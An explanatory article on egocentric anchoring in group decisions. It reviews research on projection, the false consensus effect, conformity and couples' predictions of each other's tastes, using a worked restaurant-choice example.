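# Egocentric anchoring in group decisions: how people weigh their own preferences against those of others

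## What is egocentric anchoring in a group decision?

Egocentric anchoring is the tendency to judge a question from one's own point of view and then adjust too little for other people's different views. It matters for group decisions because many of the things people choose, such as a restaurant, a film or a holiday, are shared by several people. The person choosing knows her own tastes directly but has to guess or ask about everyone else's. She can therefore choose an option closer to her own favourite than the group's combined tastes justify.

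Suppose Anna, Ben and Cara are choosing between two restaurants for dinner, and each of them rates both out of 10.

| | Anna | Ben | Cara | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 9 | 3 | 4 | 5.33 |
| Italian | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6.33 |

These ratings record each person's own preference, meaning how much she or he likes an option without considering anyone else. The dinner is a joint choice, meaning one option that every member of the group receives. Joint choices differ from buying something for oneself and from buying a gift. According to George Mason University's *Why choosing stuff to share is an ordeal* (2026), the marketing researcher Sharaya Jones and her co-authors ran seven experiments in which they randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to choose for themselves, for another person or for sharing. UC Riverside (2025) noted in its account of the same work that most earlier research on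 purchases had focused on people choosing for themselves.

To choose one dinner from three sets of ratings, the group needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns individual preferences into a group choice. Italian wins if the group averages the ratings. It also wins by majority vote, since Ben and Cara both prefer it, and under a rule that protects the worst-off member, since its lowest rating is 6 and Thai's is 3.

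If Anna chooses for everyone, she scores each restaurant by giving her own rating a weight w, called her own-weight, and splitting the rest evenly between Ben's and Cara's ratings. Their ratings average 3.5 for Thai and 6.5 for Italian, so her scores are 9w + 3.5(1 − w) for Thai and 6w + 6.5(1 − w) for Italian. Thai's score minus Italian's is 6w − 3, so Thai wins when w is above 0.5. At 0.5, both restaurants score 6.25.

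The equal-weight benchmark in a group of n people is an own-weight of 1/n, here one third. Any higher own-weight is egocentric. If Anna's own-weight is between one third and one half, she favours herself but makes the same choice as she would with equal weights. At 0.4, for example, she scores Thai at 5.7 and Italian at 6.3, so the group still eats Italian food. A sensible joint choice is therefore weak evidence that the chooser weighed everyone alike.

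The benchmark is a convention that treats every member the same and assumes that a 9 from Anna means as much as a 9 from Ben. Experiments can show that people depart from one third, but not that one third is right. If it is Anna's birthday, for example, all three may agree that her ratings should count for more.

### Where the pull can enter

If Anna picks Thai, she may have misjudged what the others like. Projection, written a, is the share of one's own rating in one's estimate of somebody else's, where 0 is none and 1 means assuming that they are just like oneself. With a at 0.5, Anna puts Ben's rating of Thai at 6, halfway between his 3 and her 9, and Cara's at 6.5. Her estimates for Italian are also 6 and 6.5. Even if she gives all three people equal weight, Thai wins by 7.17 to 6.17 because her estimates of Ben's and Cara's ratings are wrong. With these ratings, any projection above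 0.25 changes her choice from Italian to Thai.

Or she may know that Ben's rating is 3 and Cara's is 4 but give them less weight than her own, which is called egocentric weighting. If she gives her own ratings a weight of 0.6, she scores Thai at 6.8 and Italian at 6.2.

Anna may also hold on to her first opinion once the others speak. Suppose she decides, before anybody says anything, that Thai would suit the table about 8 out of 10. Ben says 4, and Anna comes down to 7. Her weight of advice, the distance she moved towards Ben as a fraction of the distance between them, is one point out of four, or 0.25. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger call this egocentric discounting of other people's opinions. It requires a first opinion, and Yaniv et al. (2012) distinguish people who form a preliminary view before asking others, and so have to revise it, from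 people who ask before they have a view. Anna's 8 is a judgement about the group. It is well above the table's average of 5.33, so projection or a high own-weight has probably already affected it. Her slowness to revise it is a separate matter, because someone who started from a fair estimate could be just as slow.

These explanations call for different remedies, since showing Anna the table of ratings would correct projection but would not change a high own-weight. We cannot tell from her choice of Thai which is at work, and an observer who sees only her choices will infer an own-weight that mixes her true weighting with projection.

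Jern and Kemp (2014), in *Reasoning about social choices and social relationships*, use a formula that separates a chooser's beliefs about another person's preferences from the weight she gives them. Alice picks one type of candy that both she and Bob will receive. She values each candy at w_A·u_A + γ·w_B·u_B, where u_A is how much she likes it, u_B is how much she believes Bob likes it, and the two weights sum to 1. γ is +1 if Bob's pleasure counts in a candy's favour and −1 if it counts against it, as it might between enemies. Projection distorts u_B without changing the weights, whereas egocentric weighting raises w_A.

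Jern and Kemp then told 80 people three of four facts about such a pair and asked them to judge the fourth. The facts were Alice's favourite candy, what she thought Bob's favourite was, whether the two were friends, strangers or enemies, and which candy she picked. A model that tied the weights and the sign to the relationship predicted the answers better than one that left the relationship out. This is evidence about how onlookers explain a shared choice, but it doesn't show what weights real choosers use, because none of the 80 chose candy for anybody.

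### Selfishness over money, and conformity

Egocentric weighting resembles selfishness, and the two can occur together, but standard measures of selfishness capture how people weigh payoffs rather than preferences. In a dictator game, one person decides how much money she and another person get, and more for one usually means less for the other. In the experiment in *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024), people chose between a payment to themselves and a payment to someone else. On average, they were indifferent when their own payment was about 47 per cent of the other person's, so they cared roughly twice as much about their own money.

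When Anna and Ben go out to dinner together, both get the same restaurant, and they conflict only because they like different things. Ballyk (2025), in *Preference Aggregation in Social Choice Under Risk*, distinguishes this kind of conflict from the one in dictator games, which measure how a person trades her own payoff against another's. Her experiment measures how a person trades her own preferences against another's. Participants chose between a 50 per cent chance of $10 and a certain sum, which rose from nothing to $10 in steps of 25 cents, and their choice applied to both themselves and an anonymous recipient. For each sum, they could insist on one option or go with whichever the recipient preferred. A generous person might well insist on the gamble because she is convinced it is the better deal for both. Ballyk leaves to future research how far altruism about payoffs and altruism about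 preferences coincide.

Conformity is the opposite tendency, to move from one's own view towards that of others. In a classic experiment in the 1950s, Solomon Asch had people match the length of lines after a row of confederates had given an obviously wrong answer. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated it in Bern with 210 participants, each seated among five confederates. They gave the wrong answer 33 per cent of the time, and 25 per cent when correct answers earned money. On political questions, 38 per cent of answers conformed.

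Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, had already shown that two forces could produce such results. Normative influence is the pressure to meet other people's expectations, and informational influence is the readiness to accept what others report "as evidence about reality". To isolate normative influence, they had some participants answer anonymously, by pressing a button behind a partition, and promised them theatre tickets if their group made few errors. These participants went along with the group's mistakes an average of 12.5 times over two series of 18 judgements, compared with 5.9 times for people who answered in the same way without a shared goal. Seven of the 15 participants who were promised tickets said, without being asked, that they felt an obligation to the others.

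If Anna gives way and says "Italian", she may have weighed Ben's and Cara's tastes fairly, or she may simply not want to be the awkward one. Conformity can also hide egocentrism if someone privately overweights her own taste but gives it up in company. In Deutsch and Gerard's face-to-face sessions, people who wrote down their own answer before hearing the others made 1.7 socially influenced errors on average, compared with 7.1 for people who wrote nothing. These figures are rough because each condition had only 12 or 13 people, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that just writing down a first opinion makes it much easier to hold on to.

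### Matters of taste and matters of fact

Asch's line-judgment task had a correct answer, and everyone in the room knew it. If Anna thinks the Thai kitchen closes at ten and Ben thinks it closes at nine, his belief is evidence that hers is wrong, and ignoring it will make her less accurate. Matters of taste have "no universal, objective truth" (Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog, 2017, *Social learning strategies for matters of taste*), so Ben's rating of 3 for Thai food is not evidence that Anna's 9 is mistaken.

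Other people's tastes can help a person predict what she will like, because tastes overlap. Analytis and his co-authors simulated how well different strategies predict a person's enjoyment, using some 14,000 people's ratings of 100 jokes. People with plenty of experience did best by relying mostly on those whose past ratings resembled their own. Beginners could not reliably tell who resembled them, so they did better by going with the average. In *Receiving advice on matters of taste* (2011), Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky found in experiments on choosing music that people who discriminate finely in a domain look for an adviser similar to themselves rather than for the majority opinion. Less discriminating people were less inclined to do this. According to the theoretical model in *The Wisdom of Crowds in Matters of Taste*, how much a crowd can help also depends on how diverse it is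 and how close its preferences are to those of the person asking.

Some discounting of others is reasonable in group decisions. In *Flexible integration of social information despite interindividual differences in reward* (Witt, Toyokawa and colleagues, 2024), people in groups of four each searched a private grid for high rewards and could see what the others had found. The four grids were similar but not identical, as people's tastes are. The model that best described participants' behaviour used the others' findings but treated them as noisier than a person's own observations. This strategy also outperformed its rivals in evolutionary simulations, so discounting was the better policy in that task.

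All this applies when Anna is choosing only for herself. In a joint choice, the aim is to suit all three people. Ben's 3 is then one of the three ratings in the sum, not a noisy hint about how much Anna will enjoy the evening. It deserves a full third of the weight, however odd his tastes seem to her. Someone who applied the sensible habits of choosing alone to a shared choice would appear egocentric without any ill will.

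Joint choices also have a factual part. Whether Thai food is good is a matter of taste, but Ben's rating of 3 is a fact, and Anna can be wrong about it. Researchers can therefore score projection as an error by comparing her guess with his rating, but they can compare own-weight only with the benchmark. Clinging to a first opinion can be checked against a fact if the opinion was about closing times, but not if it was about cuisine.

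### Where the idea came from

Psychologists first used anchoring to explain how people estimate numbers. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, lists it as one of three heuristics, or mental shortcuts, that usually work well but sometimes lead to systematic errors. People start from some value, the anchor, and tend to adjust too little from it. In one demonstration, a wheel of fortune produced a number, and people then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 when it stopped at 65. People can also supply the anchor themselves. Students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8, which is 40,320. The median estimate was 512 for those who saw the product written starting from 1, and 2,250 for those who saw it starting from 8. Presumably both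 groups multiplied the first few terms and extrapolated from there. In a group decision, a person's own preference is also an anchor they supply themselves.

Davis, Hoch and Ragsdale (1986), in *An anchoring and adjustment model of spousal predictions*, applied the idea to married couples, treating one's own preference as the starting value for guessing a partner's. Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004), in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*, then proposed it as a literal description of how adults take another person's point of view. In their account, a person starts from her own perception and moves away from it in jumps, checking after each one whether the new value could plausibly be the other person's, and stops when it could. Suppose Anna thinks Ben could plausibly rate Thai food anywhere from 2 to 5. Starting from her own 9, she tries 8, then 7, then 6, and stops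 at 5, the plausible rating closest to her own. His true rating is 3, so her guess is too high by a third of the gap between their ratings. The same error in all her guesses would be enough to make the group choose the Thai restaurant, even with everyone's preferences weighted equally.

Epley and his co-authors distinguished this process from simpler models of projection, which have no effortful steps and no stopping rule. A projection of one third describes Anna's final guess, but she could have reached it by another process. They also expected the process to operate mainly when people have to infer someone else's view, and less often with family and close friends, whose views they already know. That expectation fits a little awkwardly with a model that Davis and his colleagues built for husbands and wives. It also matters for the dinner example, since people mostly eat with people they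 know.

Researchers still use this account. In *The emergence of egocentric biases when comparing others*, Rodríguez Aramendía and Kaplan (2026) asked 118 people how likely they themselves, two fictitious individuals and two social groups were to do various everyday things. The longer participants took to rate someone else, the further that rating was from their own, as one would expect if people need time to adjust away from their own answer. Participants also rated the individuals closer to themselves than they rated the groups. Rodríguez Aramendía and Kaplan call the timing analysis exploratory, and it concerns strangers described on paper, so participants had little to go on besides a short description and themselves.

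## How far do people use their own tastes to predict what others want?

Husbands and wives have usually had years to learn each other's tastes, so they should need projection less than most people do. For their anchoring model of couples' predictions, Davis, Hoch and Ragsdale ran five experiments in which 220 husbands and wives predicted how much their partners would like 20 new product concepts.

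The couples predicted each other's preferences poorly. *Older but not wiser* (Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd, 2010) reports a correlation of 0.27 between predicted and actual preferences in these experiments. A correlation of 1 would mean that predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the partner's ratings, and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated. Almost half of the husbands and wives would have predicted better by reporting their own preferences.

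Suppose a wife rates a new kitchen gadget 6 out of 10 and her husband rates it 7. She thinks he dislikes gadgets, so she predicts 4 and misses by three points. If she had predicted her own rating, she would have missed by one. For people like her, adjusting made predictions less accurate, which doesn't quite fit the usual description of anchoring as adjusting too little. Some people may well have adjusted too little on some products, but many also adjusted in the wrong direction.

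Other researchers have found higher correlations, mostly when people predicted everyday attitudes and activities. Scheibehenne and his co-authors collected figures from Hoch's later work and from Swann and Gill (1997), who studied activities such as cleaning a room, going to a bar or playing board games.

| Who predicted whom | What they predicted | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Spouses predicting each other | New product concepts | 0.27 |
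| Spouses predicting each other | Attitudes, interests and purchases | 0.51 |
| People predicting the average American consumer | Attitudes, interests and purchases | 0.08 |
| Couples predicting each other | Everyday activities | 0.57 |
| College roommates predicting each other | Everyday activities | 0.44 |

These correlations show how accurate people were, but not whether they relied on themselves too much or too little. Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, modelled how much weight people should have given their own positions relative to whatever else they knew about the person or group they were predicting. His participants predicted the attitudes of the average married American consumer, their average fellow graduate student or their spouse. Although they assumed a good deal of agreement with themselves, 65 per cent could have predicted more accurately by giving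 their own positions more weight.

Among people predicting the average consumer, 63 per cent projected their own tastes too much, compared with 24 per cent of those predicting a spouse and 16 per cent of those predicting fellow students. Hoch's explanation is that people had trouble identifying other useful information about the target and using it consistently. Someone who remembers her husband's dislike of clutter when judging some products but forgets it for others may predict his preferences less accurately than if she had ignored it.

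### Do couples improve with time?

Scheibehenne and colleagues compared 38 young couples, together for about two years on average, with 20 older couples, together for almost 41. Each person rated 40 dishes, 40 films and 38 kitchenette designs on a four-point scale, then predicted their partner's ratings. The researchers chose uncommon items, such as a Camembert omelette with chanterelles, so that people could not rely on remembering what their partner had said about them. The young couples predicted the exact rating for 42.2 per cent of the items and the older couples for 36.5 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. Both age groups thought they had got about 62 per cent right.

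These scores look better when compared with the participants' own consistency. When 100 of them rated the items again six to eight weeks later, they repeated their earlier rating only 53.1 per cent of the time, so nobody could have expected to predict them much better than that. But some very simple strategies would have done almost as well as the participants did, or better. If older people had simply given their own ratings, they would have matched their partner on 34.3 per cent of the items, about two points below their actual score. If they had always given the most common rating among people of their partner's age, they would have been right 44.1 per cent of the time. That second comparison is a little unfair, since the researchers worked out the most common ratings afterwards and the participants would have had to guess them.

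Projection is a likely reason for the older couples' lower scores. When partners had given the same rating, older and younger people were about equally accurate, at 56.4 and 57.9 per cent. When partners disagreed, older people predicted their own rating for 48.0 per cent of the items, compared with 37.2 per cent for younger people. Older people were right about only 26.1 per cent of these items, compared with 33.9 per cent for younger people. The researchers suggest that people in long relationships may assume too much similarity, or may stop paying attention because they think they already know their partner. But the researchers did not follow couples over time, and they acknowledge that weaker hearing or memory, or differences between generations, could have contributed.

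A much larger study, Scheibehenne, Mata and Richter's *Accuracy of Food Preference Predictions in Couples* (2018), found instead that couples who had been together longer predicted each other's tastes more accurately. The participants were 2,854 members of a representative German household panel who lived with their partners. Each couple rated six foods from a list of 18, such as honey, peanuts, liquorice and tofu sausage, and each partner predicted the other's ratings. Age made no difference once the researchers controlled for relationship length. Couples in longer relationships also had more similar tastes, which makes one's own taste a better guide to a partner's. The researchers cite a meta-analysis of 27 studies, most of them on other kinds of judgement, which found no link between accuracy and relationship length.

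For everyday food, the German sample deserves more trust than 20 older couples. The results probably also differ partly because the studies used different items. A husband has seen whether his wife puts honey on her toast, but he has to infer what she would think of an omelette that neither of them has tried. Epley and his co-authors expected people to start from their own tastes mainly when they have to infer like this. A couple choosing between two restaurants they know well is roughly in the position of the German panel, while a couple choosing a holiday in a country neither has visited is closer to guessing about kitchenettes.

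### One's own choice as a sample of one

Psychologists have more often studied projection by asking people how common their own choices are. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". The 48 who agreed estimated, on average, that 62.2 per cent of their peers would agree, while those who refused estimated 33.0 per cent, so at least one group's average was wrong.

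Ross and his co-authors called this pattern the false consensus effect. People who make a choice think it is more common than people who chose otherwise do, though they may still think it rare. Someone who walks a tightrope between skyscrapers knows that few others would, but presumably thinks it less odd than the rest of us do. In another of their studies, students who preferred brown bread thought that 52.5 per cent of students shared their taste, while students who preferred white bread thought that 37.4 per cent preferred brown. But students who liked basketball better than football thought basketball slightly less popular than the football supporters did. The effect also appears in shopping. According to the research blog Data Colada, 42 per cent of people in one sample had bought laundry detergent. The buyers guessed that 69 per cent of others had done so, and the non-buyers guessed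 29 per cent.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes objected in 1989 that such estimates may be perfectly rational, because a person's own choice is evidence about what other people choose. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, set out his argument with an urn of 100 chips, each of them red or blue, where every possible mixture is equally likely. Before anyone draws a chip, the best estimate of the share of blue chips is 50 per cent. After n draws, of which k were blue, the best estimate is approximately

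(k + 1) / (n + 2).

Someone who has drawn a single blue chip should therefore estimate that 2/3 of the chips are blue, and someone who has drawn a single red chip should estimate 1/3. Both have reasoned correctly, yet their estimates differ by 33 percentage points, slightly more than the 29-point difference between the students in the sandwich-board study.

Dawes (1999) later complained that even some psychology professors fail to see that "it is possible to infer base rates from single observations". (A base rate is how common something is in a population.) In his view, people call this inference a false consensus effect only when the observation is about oneself.

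In the dinner example, suppose Anna likes Thai food and knows nothing about other people's tastes. She should put the chance that Ben likes it at two thirds. If Ben tells her that he doesn't, she should put the chance that Cara likes it at one half, because her own taste and Ben's count equally.

The urn example overstates how much a single case should count, because people usually know something about others beforehand. If Anna had already asked ten people and five of them liked Thai food, liking it herself would raise her estimate only from 50 to 54 per cent, and disliking it would lower her estimate to 46 per cent. A gap of eight points would then be reasonable, but 29 would be too large. So we can't tell from the Stanford students' estimates alone whether they projected too much, because that depends on how much they already knew about their peers.

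### Tests for excessive projection

One way around this problem is to compare people who have the same information. Suppose Anna likes Thai food, Ben does not, and each knows the other's answer. Both then know of one person who likes it and one who doesn't. If they started from similar beliefs, they should make the same estimate for everyone else. Any remaining difference in the direction of their own tastes is excess projection.

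Krueger and Clement showed 97 students the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly". The students agreed or disagreed, estimated how many people would agree, and then saw an answer that supposedly came from a randomly drawn earlier participant. Afterwards, those who agreed while the other person disagreed estimated that 58.9 per cent of people would agree, compared with 47.2 per cent among those who disagreed while the other person agreed. Overall, the students' own answer shifted their estimate by about 21 points and the other person's by about 10. The students also expected the other person to project their own answer onto others about as much as they did themselves, but thinking about this hardly changed their estimates.

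More information about others did not remove the difference. In another experiment, Krueger and Clement described the sandwich-board study to 222 students and told them about one, then three, and finally 20 participants, all of whom had agreed to wear the board. After hearing about all 20, students who said they would have agreed themselves estimated that 66.7 per cent of people would agree, while those who would have refused estimated 51.8 per cent. A student's own choice was only one answer among 21, which justifies a gap of less than five points. A separate group made similar estimates about chips in an urn, and three quarters of them still estimated 50 per cent after seeing one blue chip. People who ignore a single draw from an urn are probably not treating their own choice as a single draw either, so their estimates about other people may resemble Dawes's rational inference without coming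 from the same reasoning.

Krueger and Clement also measured excess projection over many questions at once, by checking whether a person's errors lean towards her own answers. Suppose that 70 per cent of filmgoers like actors A and B, and 30 per cent like actors C and D. A woman who likes A, B and C but not D can reasonably guess that A, B and C are more popular than D. If she guesses 80 per cent for each of A, B and C and 20 per cent for D, she overestimates the popularity of the actors she likes and underestimates D's, so she projects too much. If she instead guesses 60 per cent for each of A, B and C and 40 per cent for D, she ranks the actors in the same order, but her errors no longer lean towards her favourites.

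They applied this measure to 122 students, who judged 40 statements from a personality questionnaire, such as "I would like to be a singer". Students who wanted to be singers estimated that 56.5 per cent of adults shared the wish, while the others estimated 39.7 per cent. The true figure was 43 per cent. The average correlation between students' errors and their own answers was small, at 0.16, but the bias persisted when the researchers warned students about it or showed them the correct figure after each guess.

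Yet projection also gave the students their modest accuracy. When Krueger and Clement controlled for it, the correlation between the estimated and true figures fell from 0.07 to almost nothing. The students could have done better by projecting more when their answers were typical and less when they were unusual, but they projected equally in both cases.

Experiments that pay people for accurate predictions have produced a different result. In *The False Consensus Effect Disappears if Representative Information and Monetary Incentives Are Given*, Engelmann and Strobel (2001) had groups of 16 people make simple choices, such as whether to take their payment immediately or a month later with 10 per cent interest. In half of the rounds, participants saw the choices of four randomly selected people before estimating what the remaining 11 had chosen. They gave their own choice less weight than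 the choices they saw, which is the opposite of excess projection.

Engelmann and Strobel (2004) followed up in *The False Consensus Effect* by varying how easily people could find out what others had done. Each member of a group of four decided whether to start a lottery, which took 2 euros from everyone in the group and gave 10 euros to one of them at random. The participants then estimated how many of the 12 people in three other groups had started one, and could earn 15 euros for an exact answer. Some saw how many lotteries their own group had started. Others saw only their own payout, from which they could work out the same number. For example, someone who began with 10 euros, started a lottery and finished with 16 could infer that exactly one other person had started one.

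Among the people who saw the number, nine groups had members who had made different choices. In seven of them, those who had started a lottery gave lower estimates than those who had not, so the estimates leaned away from the participants' own choices. Among the people who saw only their payout, the estimates leaned towards the participants' own choices in all ten such groups. These participants spent less time on their estimates, an average of 59 seconds compared with 77, so most of them probably did not try to work out the number. Engelmann and Strobel conclude that the cause is a failure to process information, not egocentricity.

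That conclusion is hard to extend to Krueger and Clement's students, who did not have to work anything out. They read what other people had supposedly answered and still gave it less weight than their own answer. But they earned nothing for accuracy, and some may have suspected that the answers were invented. Money alone cannot explain the results, because Engelmann and Strobel offered the same 15 euros to the people who projected and the people who didn't. Perhaps people need both a reason to be accurate and information they cannot overlook, but neither pair of researchers varied the two separately.

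The information did not make people better at the task either. Of the 48 participants who saw the number of lotteries, 6 gave an exactly correct estimate, compared with 10 of the 48 who saw only their payout. Three other people are a small sample, and Engelmann and Strobel suspect that participants who saw the number gave it too much weight.

A group choosing a restaurant has both sorts of information. Ben may say that he hates Thai food, or Anna may have to remember that he left most of his curry the last time they had it. If the lottery results also apply to choosing restaurants, she will take into account what Ben says but overlook the uneaten curry.

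### Learning someone else's preferences

People also learn each other's tastes gradually, and their own preferences can influence that learning from the start. In a laboratory experiment in Cambridge, 31 people who had fasted for three hours bid money for snacks and then chose one snack from each of 20 pairs. They then had to learn which snack in each pair an earlier participant had chosen. After each guess, the computer marked one snack as the right answer, but 20 per cent of the time it marked the wrong one. Each pair came up 30 times, and every correct guess earned a penny.

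The participants made more mistakes on pairs where the other person's choice differed from their own, even over the last ten presentations of each pair, when practice no longer improved their scores. In the best-fitting of several learning models the researchers compared, people began by assuming that the other person shared their preferences, and feedback gradually replaced this belief. Their own preferences also had a lasting effect, biasing them towards the snack they preferred when they answered. In the dinner example, Anna might learn that Ben prefers Italian food and still sometimes say "Thai" when somebody asks what he would like.

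Some of this influence has nothing to do with perspective-taking. Another 30 people did the same task without knowing that the correct answers were somebody's choices, and their own preferences influenced their guesses in much the same way. People who knew they were learning about a person did better only on the first guess about each pair, before any feedback, because they took account of which snacks are generally popular.

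The researchers then simulated learners with different degrees of self-reliance. Over the whole task, a learner influenced by her own preferences as much as the participants were got about 0.7 percentage points more answers right than a learner who ignored them. The gain is small because almost anybody can learn the right answer from 30 rounds of feedback. It was larger early on, when the best learner who used her own preferences only as an initial belief was ahead by 7.2 points on the first guess. When the researchers replaced people's real preferences with random ones, so that one person's taste no longer predicted another's, relying on one's own preferences became a disadvantage.

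### When projection becomes a bias

Projection is reasonable to the extent that people resemble those they are judging and lack better information about them. Suppose Anna knows that people give restaurants an average of 5 out of 10, and that the correlation between her ratings and those of people like Ben is 0.25. If she and Ben spread their ratings equally widely, her best guess about his rating of a Thai restaurant that she rates 9 is

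5 + 0.25 × (9 − 5) = 6.

That is also what she guessed in the opening example, where Ben's true rating was 3, so a guess can be badly wrong and still be the best she could make with what she knew. A guess of 8 would be harder to defend, since it implies a correlation of 0.75. To tell whether someone is biased, researchers therefore need her guesses about many options and a measure of how closely her tastes match the other person's. Hoch made this comparison and found that people projected too much mainly when predicting the average consumer.

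People should also project less as they get better information about others. Once Ben has said that he gives Thai food a 3, Anna's own rating of 9 is no further help in predicting his, and any influence it still has on her estimate is a bias. In Krueger and Clement's experiments, this bias persisted after others had spoken. In Engelmann and Strobel's, it vanished when the information was easy to see, and in the snack experiment it shrank with practice but did not disappear entirely.

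Accuracy averaged over all the options can be misleading for a joint choice. If Anna, Ben and Cara all have the same favourite, Anna will choose it for them whether or not she projects. Her guesses affect the outcome when tastes differ, which is when projection is least accurate and when both age groups in the kitchenette study predicted worst. Hoch's spouses may therefore have been right to rely on themselves more when predicting a long list of attitudes, but the same habit could still lead them to choose the wrong restaurant.

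## Do people really start from their own view and then adjust?

Anna may have started from her own rating of 9 and worked down in steps to her guess that Ben would rate Thai food 5, as Epley and his co-authors propose. But she could have reached 5 in a single step, by combining her own rating with a rough memory of Ben's and giving hers a third of the weight. Her guess fits both explanations, so we cannot tell from it whether she adjusted from her own rating.

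If people move away from their own view in steps that each take time and effort, guesses that end up further from that view should take longer. People in a hurry should stop sooner, so their guesses should be closer to their own view. People who are paid for accuracy should keep adjusting for longer, so their guesses should be further from their own view.

### Evidence for step-by-step adjustment

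Epley and his co-authors tested these predictions in five experiments, three of which used stories about a man called Tom. In one story, Tom sees a comedian and leaves a friend a message saying that you have to see this man to believe how hilarious he is. Some students read that Tom had loved the show and others that he had hated it, but the friend did not know which.

In the first experiment, 70 students scored messages like this from −1 for sincere to 1 for sarcastic. Students who judged what Tom meant gave an average of 0.61 when his experience had been bad and −0.52 when it had been good. Students who predicted how the friend would take the message gave averages of 0.34 and −0.27. They allowed for the friend not knowing about Tom's experience, but their own knowledge of it still moved their predictions about half as far as it moved the other group's judgements. A one-step blend would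 also produce this partial correction.

The second experiment was a better test because it varied how long people had to answer. Of 96 students, half had three seconds to predict whether the friend would hear sarcasm, and half could take as long as they liked. The hurried students predicted sarcasm 66 per cent of the time after a bad experience and 28 per cent after a good one. For the unhurried students, the figures were 50 and 45 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The hurried students also took longer to answer when they predicted that the friend would disagree with their own interpretation (1,013 milliseconds) than when they predicted agreement (820 milliseconds).

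To test incentives, the researchers gave 61 students cups of Coke and Pepsi, and the students knew which was which. The students then estimated how many people could tell the drinks apart without knowing this. In an earlier test, half the people who tried had succeeded. The students guessed 64.8 per cent on average, but those who could win a $50 gift certificate for the best estimate guessed 54.4 per cent.

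A fourth experiment used head movements, because nodding is thought to make people readier to accept an idea and head-shaking less ready. The researchers played 53 students part of a Queen song backwards, after telling some of them to listen for a phrase about smoking marijuana. The phrase was heard by 88 per cent of the students who had been told about it and by none of the others. All the students then estimated how many of their uninformed peers would hear it. Those who knew about the phrase guessed 55 per cent while nodding and 44 per cent while shaking their heads. Those who didn't guessed 16 per cent while nodding and 28 per cent while shaking their heads. Nodding therefore kept both groups' estimates closer to their own experience, though neither difference was statistically significant on its own.

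The fifth experiment examined where people stop adjusting. Some of the 78 students estimated what percentage of readers would take an email from Tom as sincere, and the others gave the lowest and highest percentages they found plausible.

| What students knew about Tom's experience | Average estimate | Average plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| It was bad | 60.8 | 59.3 to 73.2 |
| It was good | 78.1 | 64.1 to 78.3 |

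The estimates lay at the edge of the range nearest to the students' own interpretation, as expected if people stop at the first plausible value. Epley and his co-authors argue that if the students had blended private knowledge with other information, their estimates would have been near the middle. This is the best evidence for their stopping rule, but it depends on people using information in the same way whether they are asked for one number or two. When the researchers repeated the task with a three-second limit, the average estimates moved to 44.3 and 83.1, outside the ranges, while the ranges hardly changed. The researchers infer that people produce a range by a different process from a single estimate. If so, the ranges may not show what the students making single estimates found plausible.

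All five experiments were about what other people would perceive, not what they would like. Tamir and Mitchell (2013), in *Anchoring and adjustment during social inferences*, came closer to preferences by studying attitudes. In three studies, participants judged another person's attitudes and reported their own. They took longer to answer for the other person when the two answers differed more, but only if that person was similar to them. Tamir and Mitchell conclude that people anchor on themselves when they think about someone similar.

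*Testing the similarity-projection hypothesis using the reaction time paradigm* later repeated and extended this work. Its first two studies agreed with Tamir and Mitchell, but in the third the same pattern also appeared for dissimilar people. The researchers suggest that people may project mainly when they know little about someone, however similar that person seems. The two explanations lead to different predictions for a dinner among friends, who tend to be alike but usually know each other well.

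### Does more time reduce the bias?

Anchoring researchers have tested the effect of time more directly with numbers. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, wrote the step-by-step account as a formula. They compare the person making an estimate to a frog crossing a road in jumps of equal strength, with a pause before each one. After a time t, the frog has covered

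⌊t / pause⌋ × strength,

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number of jumps. Once it has made all the jumps it is going to make, it stays where it is. If Anna moves one point every half second, she has gone from 9 to 7 after one second and reaches 5 after two. Interrupting her after one second would leave her guess closer to her own taste, but giving her ten seconds instead of two would make no difference.

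The researchers ran four experiments with 898 participants. In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true length was above or below some number. Half had two minutes for 30 rivers and spent a median of 124 seconds, compared with 266 for the others. The hints had a large effect: high ones led to estimates about 1,570 kilometres longer than low ones. But the effect was almost as large without the time limit (1,507 kilometres) as with it (1,629), and the difference could easily be due to chance.

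In another experiment, 368 people answered three general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the tallest redwood, after seeing a number that supposedly came from another participant. A seven-second limit cut the average answering time from 9.9 seconds to 4.2. Again, estimates shifted strongly towards the number, and the time limit made no significant difference.

The other two experiments are less informative because they didn't show the anchoring that time pressure was supposed to strengthen. When 290 people marked distances between cities on a line, they overshot the true value instead of staying close to the anchor. When 60 people chose between two estimates of how many times the letter b appeared in a grid, the anchor had no detectable effect. Even the two experiments that did show anchoring are not conclusive, because people under time pressure may have taken the same adjustment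 steps more quickly. Röseler and his co-authors acknowledge this but argue for abandoning the current version of the model, though they still think some kind of adjustment model is the most promising approach.

Their results are evidence against step-by-step adjustment in general, but it is less clear how far they apply to egocentrism, because the anchors were numbers supplied by the experimenters, not the participants' own perceptions or tastes. For years, many psychologists believed that people adjusted only from anchors they had generated themselves. Under that view, finding no effect of time on supplied numbers would not count against Epley's experiments.

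One study that used people's own views did find an effect of time. According to *Ideological Differences in Anchoring and Adjustment During Social Inferences*, American liberals and conservatives assumed the same degree of similarity to members of their own political group when they had to judge quickly. With enough time, liberals assumed less similarity than conservatives did. The extra time seems to have let liberals adjust away from their own views, although this result may not apply well to friends choosing a restaurant.

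### Not knowing which way to adjust

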